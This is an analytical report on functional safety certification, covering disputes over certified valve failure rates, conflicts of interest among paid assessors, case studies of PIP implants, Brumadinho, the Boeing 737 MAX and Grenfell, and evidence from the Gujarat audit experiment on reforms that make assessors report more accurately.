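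The owner of a single reactor would probably never notice, because even at the higher rate one valve has a hidden dangerous failure about once in 76 years. A company with 100 such valves could expect about 13 of these failures in ten years instead of four, which is enough to raise suspicion if its technicians record what they find. Field data is therefore most useful when companies pool it.

A threefold difference between manufacturers' figures and plant data is realistic. Summers cites American Institute of Chemical Engineers guidelines in which manufacturers' figures for pressure transmitters are three to ten times better than plant owners'. She attributes the difference to analyses that assume near-perfect conditions and leave out wear, corrosion and blocked pipes.

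Summers also criticises analysts who counted faults with no effect on the safety function as safe failures. The more of these faults a valve had, the higher its safe failure fraction. For one globe valve, counting them raised the fraction from 59.2% to 80.9%, past the 60% needed for SIL 2 without a second valve. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, published after her article, excludes such faults from the calculation, but certificates issued before that edition may contain the inflated figures.

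### Why two certifiers give different rates

Certified failure rates for the same device can differ by much more than a factor of three. exida's *Assumed 10 Demands Per Year* compares two certificates for the same solenoid valve. TÜV Rheinland's gave 4.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour and exida's gave 1.88 × 10⁻⁷, about 400 times as many. With yearly tests, the valve's PFD would be about 0.000002 using the first rate and 0.0008 using the second.

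TÜV Rheinland's certificate assumed ten demands a year. Goble's best guess is that the figure came from a cycle test. A valve that moves often has little chance to stick, but the reactor's valve may stand open for a year. The certificate stated the assumption, so an engineer who read it carefully would have known not to use the figure for this reactor.

TÜV Rheinland does not seem to have replied directly, but one of its product managers has written about the underlying problem. Schumacher and Isenberg, in *Is the mode of operation a meaningful measure for mechanical components*, explain that ageing usually dominates when a valve moves less than once a year, and wear when it moves more than once a day. They want assessors to count every movement, including those in tests and normal operation. This supports Goble's point that a cycle test is poor evidence for a valve that hardly moves. They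 also expected a European standard to make assessments more uniform, and CEN has since published one for safety-related valves, *EN 17955* (2024).

In another case, exida's failure rates were about ten times higher than TÜV Italia's for a similar product. According to exida, TÜV Italia's analyst refused to explain the method. exida suspects that the two companies define failures differently, because a TÜV engineer had once told Goble that most failures of mechanical devices were systematic and so did not belong in the calculation. exida counts all failures because, it argues, a higher rate leads to a safer design. Only exida's side of this exchange is public, and the companies compete for the same customers.

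The best defence of the narrower definition comes from plant operators. *Random Failures of Mechanical Components in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Schmitt-Pauksztat and Hablawetz, 2022), by two engineers at Bayer and BASF, analyses a database kept by NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in process plants. The data cover almost 1.5 billion operating hours from 2017 to 2019. The last column below shows what each rate would mean for a valve tested yearly.

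| Failures counted | Number | Failures per billion hours | PFD of the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 1,392 | About 1,000 | 0.0044 |
| Random, dangerous and undetected | 72 | Under 100 | Under 0.00044 |
| The same, for valve and actuator alone, without ageing | 14 | Under 25 | Under 0.00011 |

The same records can therefore support failure rates that differ by a factor of about 40. The first figure is too pessimistic for a PFD calculation because it includes safe failures and failures that plants detected immediately. Schmitt-Pauksztat and Hablawetz conclude that valves contribute negligibly to the PFD and that companies should concentrate on systematic failures. They have a point, since changing the material of a corroding valve does more for safety than recalculating its PFD.

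But a corroded valve stays open however engineers classify the cause. The number of ruptures depends on every failure that happens, so a company should leave a cause out of its calculation only once it has evidence of having removed it. On this point exida's position is stronger, at least for an owner who wants to know how often the reactor may rupture.

exida's own predictions need evidence too. Bukowski, Goble and Harris (2021), in *Comparison of Valve Failure Rates Estimated from Field Failure Data*, compared them with records for three kinds of valve, one of them in two separate periods. All four predictions fell within the 70% confidence intervals, and the paper treats this as strong support for the method.

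The study supports exida's predictions only weakly, because its records contain two failures in nearly 12 million operating hours and the intervals are therefore very wide. For the gate valve, which had no failures, exida predicted 554 failures per billion hours, and the interval runs from 155 to 1,850. If all four true rates were three times exida's predictions, they would still lie within the intervals. The study can therefore rule out some very large errors, but not the threefold error that would make the reactor miss its target.

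According to exida, a valve's failure rate depends heavily on the plant where it is used. For the same relief valve at the same site, exida predicted 226 failures per billion hours in a period of weaker safety culture and 87 in a better one. If the reactor's valve fails three times as often as its certificate states, the certificate may be wrong, or the plant may be maintaining the valve badly. The owner has to examine the failed valves to find out which.

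### "Proven in use"

Some certificates are based mainly on a product's history. IEC 61508 allows this if the records cover a specific configuration and show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough. The 61508 Association thinks this route best suits people with close access to the device in its actual application, which a manufacturer often lacks.

Many manufacturers know only about the failed devices that customers send back. Suppose 2,000 valves have each been in service for five years, a total of 87.6 million hours, and customers have returned 44 with a hidden dangerous failure. This gives the certified rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If customers threw away two out of every three failed valves without reporting them, the true rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

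For this reason, exida does not accept a study of warranty returns as the only evidence for a failure rate. It uses such studies to check an analysis built from component data, which it has calibrated against field records. The analysis depends on the quality of the component data, and exida admits that this quality is still the biggest problem, as it was when its engineers first worked on the technique in the late 1980s, before the company existed.

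Other certifiers do issue certificates based on proven use. Risknowlogy reports issuing one for a whole series of temperature sensors from Pyro Electric, an Indian manufacturer. The approach is easier to defend for simple sensors than for programmable devices, where a new software version can make earlier operating records irrelevant. A buyer should still ask which models the records cover, how the manufacturer learned of failures, and whether the sensors were used in conditions like those at the buyer's plant.

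exida's *To Accept or Not to Accept* describes a practical way to use other companies' certificates. exida accepts an accredited certificate as evidence of systematic capability, whichever certifier issued it, but checks the failure rates separately against limits from field data. It adopted the second rule after seeing certified rates 500 times lower than field experience. exida publishes these limits itself, so an owner may prefer an outside source such as Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, a Norwegian handbook based on field feedback.

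The reactor engineers could repeat the PFD calculation with three times the certified valve failure rate before they order anything. The result, 0.0068, would be a reason to look for better field data, plan more frequent tests or add a second valve in the feed line while the change is still cheap.

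## How conflicts of interest arise, and four failures of independent sign-off

The company under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor, and it can take its next project to another assessor if it dislikes the result. The levels of independence in IEC 61508 don't cover payment, so an outside consultancy can meet the strictest level and still depend on one client for most of its income.

Suppose the reactor's owner gives a consultancy six assessments a year at €10,000 each. The assessor finds that the feed valve may close too slowly, and the owner mentions that another firm would be more practical. Rejecting the function could cost the consultancy €60,000 a year. Accepting it has no visible consequences until the pressure reaches 12 bar. At 0.1 demands per year, there is about a 90% chance that this will not happen in the first year.

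This pull can affect honest assessors too. Many assessment decisions are close, such as whether a missing test record justifies qualified acceptance or rejection. An assessor who hopes for more work from the client may decide these in the client's favour without noticing.

Letting a company choose its assessor can make mistaken approvals more likely, even if money influences nobody. Suppose each assessor independently has a 20% chance of accepting a faulty design by mistake. A company that asks three of them and uses whichever verdict it likes has about a 49% chance of getting the design accepted (1 − 0.8³). Full reports are usually confidential, so the third assessor may never hear about the first two. A plant owner can make earlier assessments harder to hide by requiring suppliers to name every assessor they approached.

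### Several services from one company

Certifiers often sell other services to the companies they judge. exida describes itself as a private, employee-owned company funded by fees for its services. It certifies products, sells assessments, and certifies the working practices of system integrators. It also gives awards to products it has certified, which brings their makers publicity.

One customer praises the certifier exida for help with training and with upgrading existing processes, and another says that exida "showed us a path through this complex standard". This may mean only that exida explained the requirements. But a certifier that helped redesign a customer's development process would be partly judging its own work.

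Combining teaching with certification has practical advantages. A small manufacturer would struggle to find one expert to explain the standard and another to check the result, and a certifier that also teaches sees where engineers misunderstand the standard.

exida's second assessor is a good safeguard against mistakes, or one assessor's favouritism, but both assessors have the same employer and the same interest in keeping the customer. On its page about assessments, exida claims that a third-party assessor "removes bias and ensures an honest assessment". A third party does remove the bias of engineers who judge their own design, but not the bias towards a paying customer.

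TÜV Rheinland offers a similar mix of training, certification and assessments. Both companies are accredited product certifiers, so ISO/IEC 17065 requires them to keep certification separate from consultancy.

### What the impartiality rules require and allow

ISO/IEC 17065, in its 2012 edition, makes a product certifier responsible for its own impartiality. The certifier must keep looking for risks to it, including those that come from its owners, finances and contracts, and must show how it removes or reduces them. It also needs a mechanism that lets interested outside parties comment on its impartiality, without any single interest dominating. The rules on consultancy are more concrete:

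- The certifier may not design, make, install or maintain the products it certifies, and may not sell consultancy to its certification clients.
- Someone who has advised on a product may not review it or decide on its certificate for a set period, often two years.
- The certifier may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultancy.

A separate company in the same group may still sell consultancy, provided the certifier does not control it and the certifier's managers and decision-makers take no part in its work. The certifier may also explain its findings and clarify requirements.

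ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), which covers certifiers of management systems, recognises that payment by the client is a potential threat to impartiality. It bans these certifiers from selling management system consultancy. If a related organisation has advised the client, the accepted safeguard is to wait two years before certifying. General training does not count as consultancy if the trainer offers no client-specific solutions.

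Under both standards, the client still chooses the certifier, pays it and can leave. Neither standard limits how much of a certifier's income may come from one customer or requires the certifier to publish its full report. They also don't cover a consultancy that sells only FSAs and issues no certificates.

### Why the evidence comes from other industries

The four cases below involve a medical device, a dam, an aircraft and building materials. None concerned a SIL certificate or an FSA. In each case, courts or investigators obtained documents that outsiders would not normally see.

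| Case | Sign-off | Who paid | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP breast implants | EU certification of the implants' design and the maker's quality system | The manufacturer | Thousands of women received implants with industrial silicone |
| Brumadinho dam | Declaration in 2018 that the dam was stable | The mining company | 270 deaths |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Findings that the design complied with the rules | Boeing, as the employer | 346 deaths in two crashes |
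| Grenfell Tower | Certificates for cladding and insulation | The manufacturers | 72 deaths |

Much less is public about functional safety, partly because plant owners have no general duty to publish their assessments. An exception is exida, which has publicly criticized its competitors' failure rates, though it stands to gain from doing so. If an assessor overlooks a slow valve and the pressure never reaches the limit, nobody outside the plant will know. An absence of scandals over SIL certificates would therefore be weak evidence that the assessments behind them were good.

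The four cases show how a sign-off can go wrong, and the same arrangements exist in functional safety. They are no guide to how often assessments fail, because people investigate such cases only after a disaster.

### PIP breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. EU law put these implants in the highest risk class, so PIP needed a notified body to examine the design and audit its quality system. PIP was free to choose the body and chose TÜV Rheinland.

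According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance. In that time it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence took a similar view of the French claims. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges pointed to an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from the only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made.

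An auditor can make this comparison without knowing anything about silicone. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 implants containing 300 grams of gel each would need three tonnes of gel. If the invoices show only one tonne, the auditor should ask where the other two tonnes came from.

In case C-219/15, the German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what a notified body had to do. The EU court found no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. Several parties had argued that all these checks were optional. The court agreed that notified bodies need some discretion, but held that when there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

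The court's press release, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017), adds that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices. National law determines whether a negligent body has to compensate them.

This rule is weak because a body has to investigate only once it has evidence of a problem, and it is less likely to come across that evidence if it never looks at invoices. TÜV Rheinland could have read the invoices, since the law gave it access to all relevant information, but it did not have to until something aroused suspicion.

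In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland argues that PIP systematically hid the other silicone, that its own job was to verify procedures and not to test finished implants, and that the French criminal courts recognised it as a victim of the fraud. That recognition became final in 2018. The company's account of the EU ruling is selective, because it mentions that there is no general obligation but omits the duty to act on evidence.

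German courts have sided with TÜV Rheinland. The company's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that more than 240 decisions have gone in its favour and that the last German claim has failed. Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

French courts have disagreed with each other:

- In 2013 a lower court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay millions of euros, and in 2015 an appeal court overturned this, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports.
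- In February 2021 the court in Aix awarded €3,000 each in a case with more than 13,000 women.
- In May 2021 the Paris appeal court ruled in a case that 2,700 women had brought. The women's lawyer told the Cyprus Mail (2021) that this ended all doubt about TÜV's responsibility, while TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) stresses that the court dismissed many of the claims.
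- In February 2023 the court in Aix awarded 13 women an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).
- In May 2023 France's highest court quashed the 2021 appeal judgments in whole or in part and sent the case to Lyon, which reopened the question of liability.

In these rulings, the courts mainly criticised TÜV Rheinland for what it didn't check, rather than accusing it of seeing the industrial silicone and keeping quiet to keep a customer. The PIP case is therefore better evidence about narrow scope and deception than about conflicts of interest.

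### The Brumadinho dam and TÜV SÜD

On 25 January 2019, a waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable.

The main allegation here is that the assessors knew about the problem. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*, the subsidiary reported problems with the dam's drainage in March 2018, and Vale largely ignored its recommendations. According to the same account, TÜV SÜD's employees then noticed that the dam did not reach the necessary stability factor (its strength relative to the load on it), switched to a new and faulty calculation method, and issued the declaration.

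Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught* adds that a competitor had refused to certify the dam, so Vale turned to TÜV SÜD, whose inspectors feared losing the client. Both accounts come from organisations that campaign against corporate abuses, and TÜV SÜD denies the allegations.

The equivalent at the reactor would be an assessor who calculates a PFD of 0.0074, sees that the target is 0.005, and tries other failure rates until the function passes. A second calculation can be legitimate, because the first method may have been worse. But the assessor should explain in writing why it was worse, and someone with no stake in the result should check the explanation.

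Vale may have deceived its auditors too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) charged it with manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates. According to NYU Law's summary, *SEC v. Vale S.A*, the complaint alleges that Vale knowingly used unreliable laboratory data, concealed important information from its auditors, and removed auditors and firms who threatened its stability declarations. In 2023, Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million without admitting or denying the claims.

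If Vale hid data, as alleged, an honest auditor could have reached the wrong conclusion, but hidden data would not excuse an auditor who already had a calculation showing that the dam was too weak. If Vale removed auditors who refused to sign, as is also alleged, those who remained knew that they could be removed for refusing too.

TÜV SÜD has maintained that it has no legal responsibility for the collapse. *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (Insurance Journal, 2021) reports that the company also believes its Brazilian division and Vale complied with the local laws and standards of the time. Compliance would be a serious legal defence, but it would not show that the declaration was correct.

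More than 1,500 claimants are seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD in a civil case in Munich that has yet to be decided. Their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, report in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) that the court, which has to apply Brazilian law, will hear a technical expert and witnesses from TÜV SÜD. The claimants argue that without the certificates, there would have been evacuations, public warnings and restrictions on the mine.

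The criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in Brazil in early 2026, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). Costa (2026) reported in *Brumadinho* that the country's Superior Court of Justice took up requests in June that could invalidate the case. Munich prosecutors are running a separate investigation, and in May they expected to complete it by the end of 2026 or early 2027. On 1 December, Nascimento (2026) reported in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* that engineers who had attested the dam's stability were to testify in Munich.

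### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. In both, a faulty sensor triggered a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017, after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), about 1,500 Boeing employees acted as authorised representatives of the FAA while Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, so there were more than 60 representatives for each engineer.

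The committee found four cases in which representatives approved a misleading description or kept important information from the FAA:

- In 2013 a representative approved describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew this.
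- In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the concern and found no real violation of a requirement.
- In 2017 a representative knew that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the aircraft.

Nobody reported the simulator result outside Boeing because no specific rule required it. The representatives were checking compliance with a list of requirements that did not include the danger. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, described the aircraft in Fortune (2020) as "compliant and not safe".

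In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former managers of the 737 MAX programme knew of the survey but told the committee's staff that they did not consider such pressure a significant problem.

Pay alone doesn't explain what happened, because many of the engineers who acted for the FAA under the earlier system also worked for manufacturers. The FAA appointed those engineers individually, and they dealt regularly with a contact there. Under the newer system, Boeing appointed the representatives, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's experts. One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that engineers under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would have.

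In a survey of FAA safety staff, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed responded, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, the result suggests that a public authority can come under a company's influence without receiving fees from it.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican leaders on the committee objected to it. Boeing also disputes part of the account, pointing out that the 2013 team decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee replies that, according to the same record, the team kept the name only for internal use.

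In Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020), Boeing acknowledges mistakes and says it has learned hard lessons. In AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the FAA replies that its well-established processes have consistently produced safe designs. Congress nevertheless ordered an expert panel to review delegated certification, and the review resulted in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

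For the most dangerous systems, IEC 61508 would have required the representatives to have managers and resources separate from the development team's. Even separate managers would not have been enough if the assessors' only task was to tick off requirements.

### Grenfell Tower and the product certifiers

In June 2017 a fire that began in a fridge-freezer spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The cladding, Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE, contained polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

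The Grenfell Tower Inquiry published its final findings in September 2024. Its *Phase 2 Report* examines certificates that the British Board of Agrément (BBA) issued for this cladding and for Kingspan's K15 insulation. It also examines certificates that Local Authority Building Control issued for K15 and for Celotex's RS5000 insulation. By the time of the tower's refurbishment, such certificates had become what the inquiry calls a "powerful marketing tool".

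Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the BBA failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and investigating their products with rigour and independence. The Construction Index quotes a finding that the BBA had "an inappropriate desire to please its customers". The BBA accepted wrong and misleading wording from customers and printed it in its certificates.

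But the inquiry also found that BBA staff lacked competence and technical expertise, and that the organisation did not follow its own system of checks. A certifier with the same staff but no commercial interest could have made the same mistakes. A competent certifier would have checked each statement about fire against the test report behind it.

The certifiers' best defence is that the manufacturers misled everyone. The Independent reports that the inquiry found Arconic had "deliberately concealed from the market", from 2005 until after the fire, how dangerous the cladding was in cassette form, in which the panels have a three-dimensional shape. Cuffe cites the inquiry's view that manufacturers' "systematic dishonesty" was a very significant reason such materials were chosen.

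This excuses the BBA only in part. It could not read test results that Arconic kept from it, but it could have asked for fire tests of every form of panel that its certificate covered and refused to certify any form without them. It could also have rejected its customers' wording.

A related problem arose at Grenfell Tower itself. According to *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*, by the law firm CMS, people treated the building control inspector mainly as a source of help, when they needed an impartial check on compliance.

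The inquiry recommended a new construction regulator. The Construction Index interprets this to mean that the state would take over certification from private bodies. That would remove the competition for customers, but a state body would still need competent staff and access to every test result. It could still come under pressure from industry, as the FAA did.

### Telling the causes apart

A bad sign-off can have several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another. The table shows how the causes differ, using the reactor's slow valve as an example.

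| Cause | At the reactor | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | The assessor knows that the valve is too slow but accepts it to keep the client | Change who chooses and pays the assessor, and protect those who refuse to sign |
| Narrow scope | The contract covers only the controller, so nobody compares the valve with the process | Extend the assessment to the whole function |
| Missing access | The plant won't release the data on the new catalyst | Give the assessor a right to the data, and withhold the verdict without it |
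| Deception by the client | The plant hands over old pressure data as if it were current | Visit unannounced, compare independent records and punish fraud |

In the PIP case, an equally competent assessor with no financial interest, but with the same contract and documents, might well have reached the same verdict, since the notified body had no general duty to read the invoices and PIP concealed the evidence. At Brumadinho, if the allegations are true, such an assessor would have reached a different verdict, because the inspectors already had a result that counted against the dam.

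The 737 MAX case differs because the representatives had information that the FAA lacked. If they had been able to report directly to the FAA, it might have learned of the simulator test even if Boeing still paid them. A duty to report anything dangerous, not only rule violations, would also have dealt with the narrow scope.

Unannounced visits are one remedy aimed at deception. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each such visit to PIP had a 30% chance of finding the industrial silicone. Eight visits would then have had about a 94% chance of finding it at least once. Eight announced visits could all have missed it if PIP cleared the silicone away each time. The EU later recommended how notified bodies should conduct unannounced audits of medical device makers, in a text that Lexaris reproduces.

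One cause can also lead to another. An assessor who wants to keep a client may accept a contract that leaves out the hazard study, or may give advance notice of every visit as a courtesy. The failure then looks like the result of narrow scope or deception, although the conflict of interest came first. Court rulings rarely establish the cause, because a judge can decide that an assessor did too little without deciding why.

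For this reason, it makes sense to set the minimum scope and access rights before the company chooses an assessor, so that competing firms can't win the work by offering to examine less. The assessor would still depend on the client for the next contract. Addressing that dependence means changing how assessors are appointed and paid. Researchers have tested such changes in experiments with auditors.

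## What makes paid assessors report more accurately

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists and the state's regulator changed who chose and paid the auditors. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on functional safety assessments, but plants in Gujarat hired their auditors much as the reactor's owner hires an assessor.

### The Gujarat experiment

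Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and risked losing the certificate for a false report.

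Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the state's two largest cities. At random, they put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
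- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the re-measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

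At the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect a check. The table shows how many readings were within the legal limit.

| System | According to the auditors | According to the re-measurements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

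Under the old system, many false readings were just below the limit. Auditors reported soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of the plants, but only 19% were in that range when re-measured. Someone who invents a reading has good reason to pick one that is legal and unremarkable. For the same reason, a PFD just under its target is worth checking again.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, describes this as a 28% reduction. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to about 0.11 standard deviations.

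Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. An accurate safety assessment will likewise change little if nobody acts on a rejection.

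### Why nobody can say which change did the work

Each plant under the new system got all four changes at once, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few per group for a clear result.

The changes also depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not re-checked can keep the money and still invent the readings. If auditors are re-checked but not assigned to plants, plants can still look for a lenient one, and a reputation for leniency brings that auditor customers. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs has little choice but to skip measurements.

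Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so another change that year could have caused the increase.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and those firms reported more pollution under the new one. This rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

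### Who pays for factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers use child labour, block fire exits or underpay workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

| Difference between audits | Effect on violations found |
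|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, not the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor has taken seven more courses | 1 more |
| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, which may be chance |

Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time, so differences between factories do not explain these results. They also accounted for factories improving from one audit to the next. But nobody re-inspected the factories, so we cannot tell from the study whether the auditors who reported more violations were more accurate.

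The effect of payment, about 8%, is much smaller than the effect of the whole package in Gujarat. This may be because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually had little power to replace the auditor. If so, the client's power to choose the auditor matters more than the fee.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, and calls this moral seduction.

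Later experiments support the idea. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second group, even though no real client or fee was involved. The auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had just left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form had "bias" in its title.

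In a second experiment, 56 volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company that experts valued at $14 million. The volunteers then gave a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to the experts' figure. Sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. A fixed fee did not remove the bias. The advisers knew their role had influenced them, but on average thought it had moved their valuation by less than $1 million.

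A third experiment tested whether advisers are more accurate when they never meet their client. Those who never met the client were off by $1.4 million in the client's favour, compared with $3.5 million for those who did, but with so few people this difference may be due to chance.

These results seem to conflict with those from Gujarat, where reports became more accurate once auditors gained financially from accuracy, probably because the two studies deal with different faults. Many auditors in Gujarat must have known that their readings were false, because the usual price of an audit was too low to cover the measurements. People can stop inventing numbers once it no longer pays, but they can't as easily correct a bias that they underestimate.

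A functional safety assessor could misreport knowingly or make a biased judgment in good faith. Re-checks and bonuses should discourage an assessor from reporting a valve test that never took place. They would do less to correct an assessor who sincerely finds a thin hazard study good enough because the client seems competent. Changing whom the assessor works for is a more promising way to address that bias.

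### Eight remedies

The table compares the main options.

| Remedy | How it should help | Main cost | Use in functional safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator appoints the assessor | The client can't pick a lenient one | Someone has to match assessors to plants | Not normally; the client chooses, even among notified bodies |
| Pooled fees | The client can't withhold payment | A levy, and an authority to set the rates | Not normally |
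| Rotation | The relationship ends before it becomes too close | Each new assessor has to learn the plant | IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 do not require it |
| Ban on consultancy | Assessors don't judge their own advice or protect other sales | Small companies need two experts | Accredited certifiers only |
| Re-checks by a second assessor | A false report may come to light | The second assessor's time | Some companies do it internally |
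| Published reports | Outsiders can find mistakes and compare assessors | Trade secrets and plant security | Some product reports, but rarely plant assessments |
| Liability | A negligent verdict costs the assessor money | Insurance, lawsuits and defensive reports | Depends on national law and the contract |
| The regulator's own staff assess | The assessor has no paying client | Salaries for scarce experts | Regulators usually review and leave the assessment to the owner |

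**Appointment by a regulator** has the strongest evidence, though it was tested only as part of the Gujarat package. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market where someone other than the audited company hired the auditor. Gujarat has since become such a market, and J-PAL reports that since 2015 the regulator's software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so officials don't choose them either.

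For functional safety, the regulator could draw at random from assessors with relevant experience. A purely random draw would not be suitable, because it could assign a railway specialist to a chemical reactor. The draw will achieve less if only four people in the country know the technology, because they will keep assessing the same clients.

Pooled fees would stop a client from rewarding a favourable verdict, but the size of the fee also matters. Under the old system in Gujarat, plants paid 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Clients can likewise compare any quotation with the work required. If a functional safety assessment normally takes four to ten person-days, a price that covers only one day is a warning sign. A fixed fee also needs some check on quality, because the assessor earns the same for doing less work.

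**Rotation** already existed in Gujarat before the experiment. No audit firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, yet the reports were still unreliable. If the plant also chooses the new auditor, that auditor has the same reason to please it.

The evidence on rotation from financial auditing is mixed. In the EU, the partner in charge of an audit must change after seven years at most, and the audit firm after ten, although member states may allow much longer. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) examined 6,103 annual audits in 29 European countries. Auditors highlighted noticeably different problems in the accounts after a change of firm, but a change of partner within the firm made little difference.

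New topics are not necessarily better, however. Horton and colleagues (2021) found in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* that only a change of partner improved audit quality in Italy, which requires rotation of both audit firms and partners. A sensible compromise for a plant would be to keep one assessor from the hazard study to start-up and bring in another for the first assessment during operation.

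**A ban on consultancy** removes a motive for leniency that remains when a client changes assessors. Short and colleagues cite research by Pierce and Toffel in which monitors were more lenient when they had lucrative opportunities to sell the client something else. Plant owners could write such a ban into the contract at little cost where the impartiality rules for accredited certifiers don't apply.

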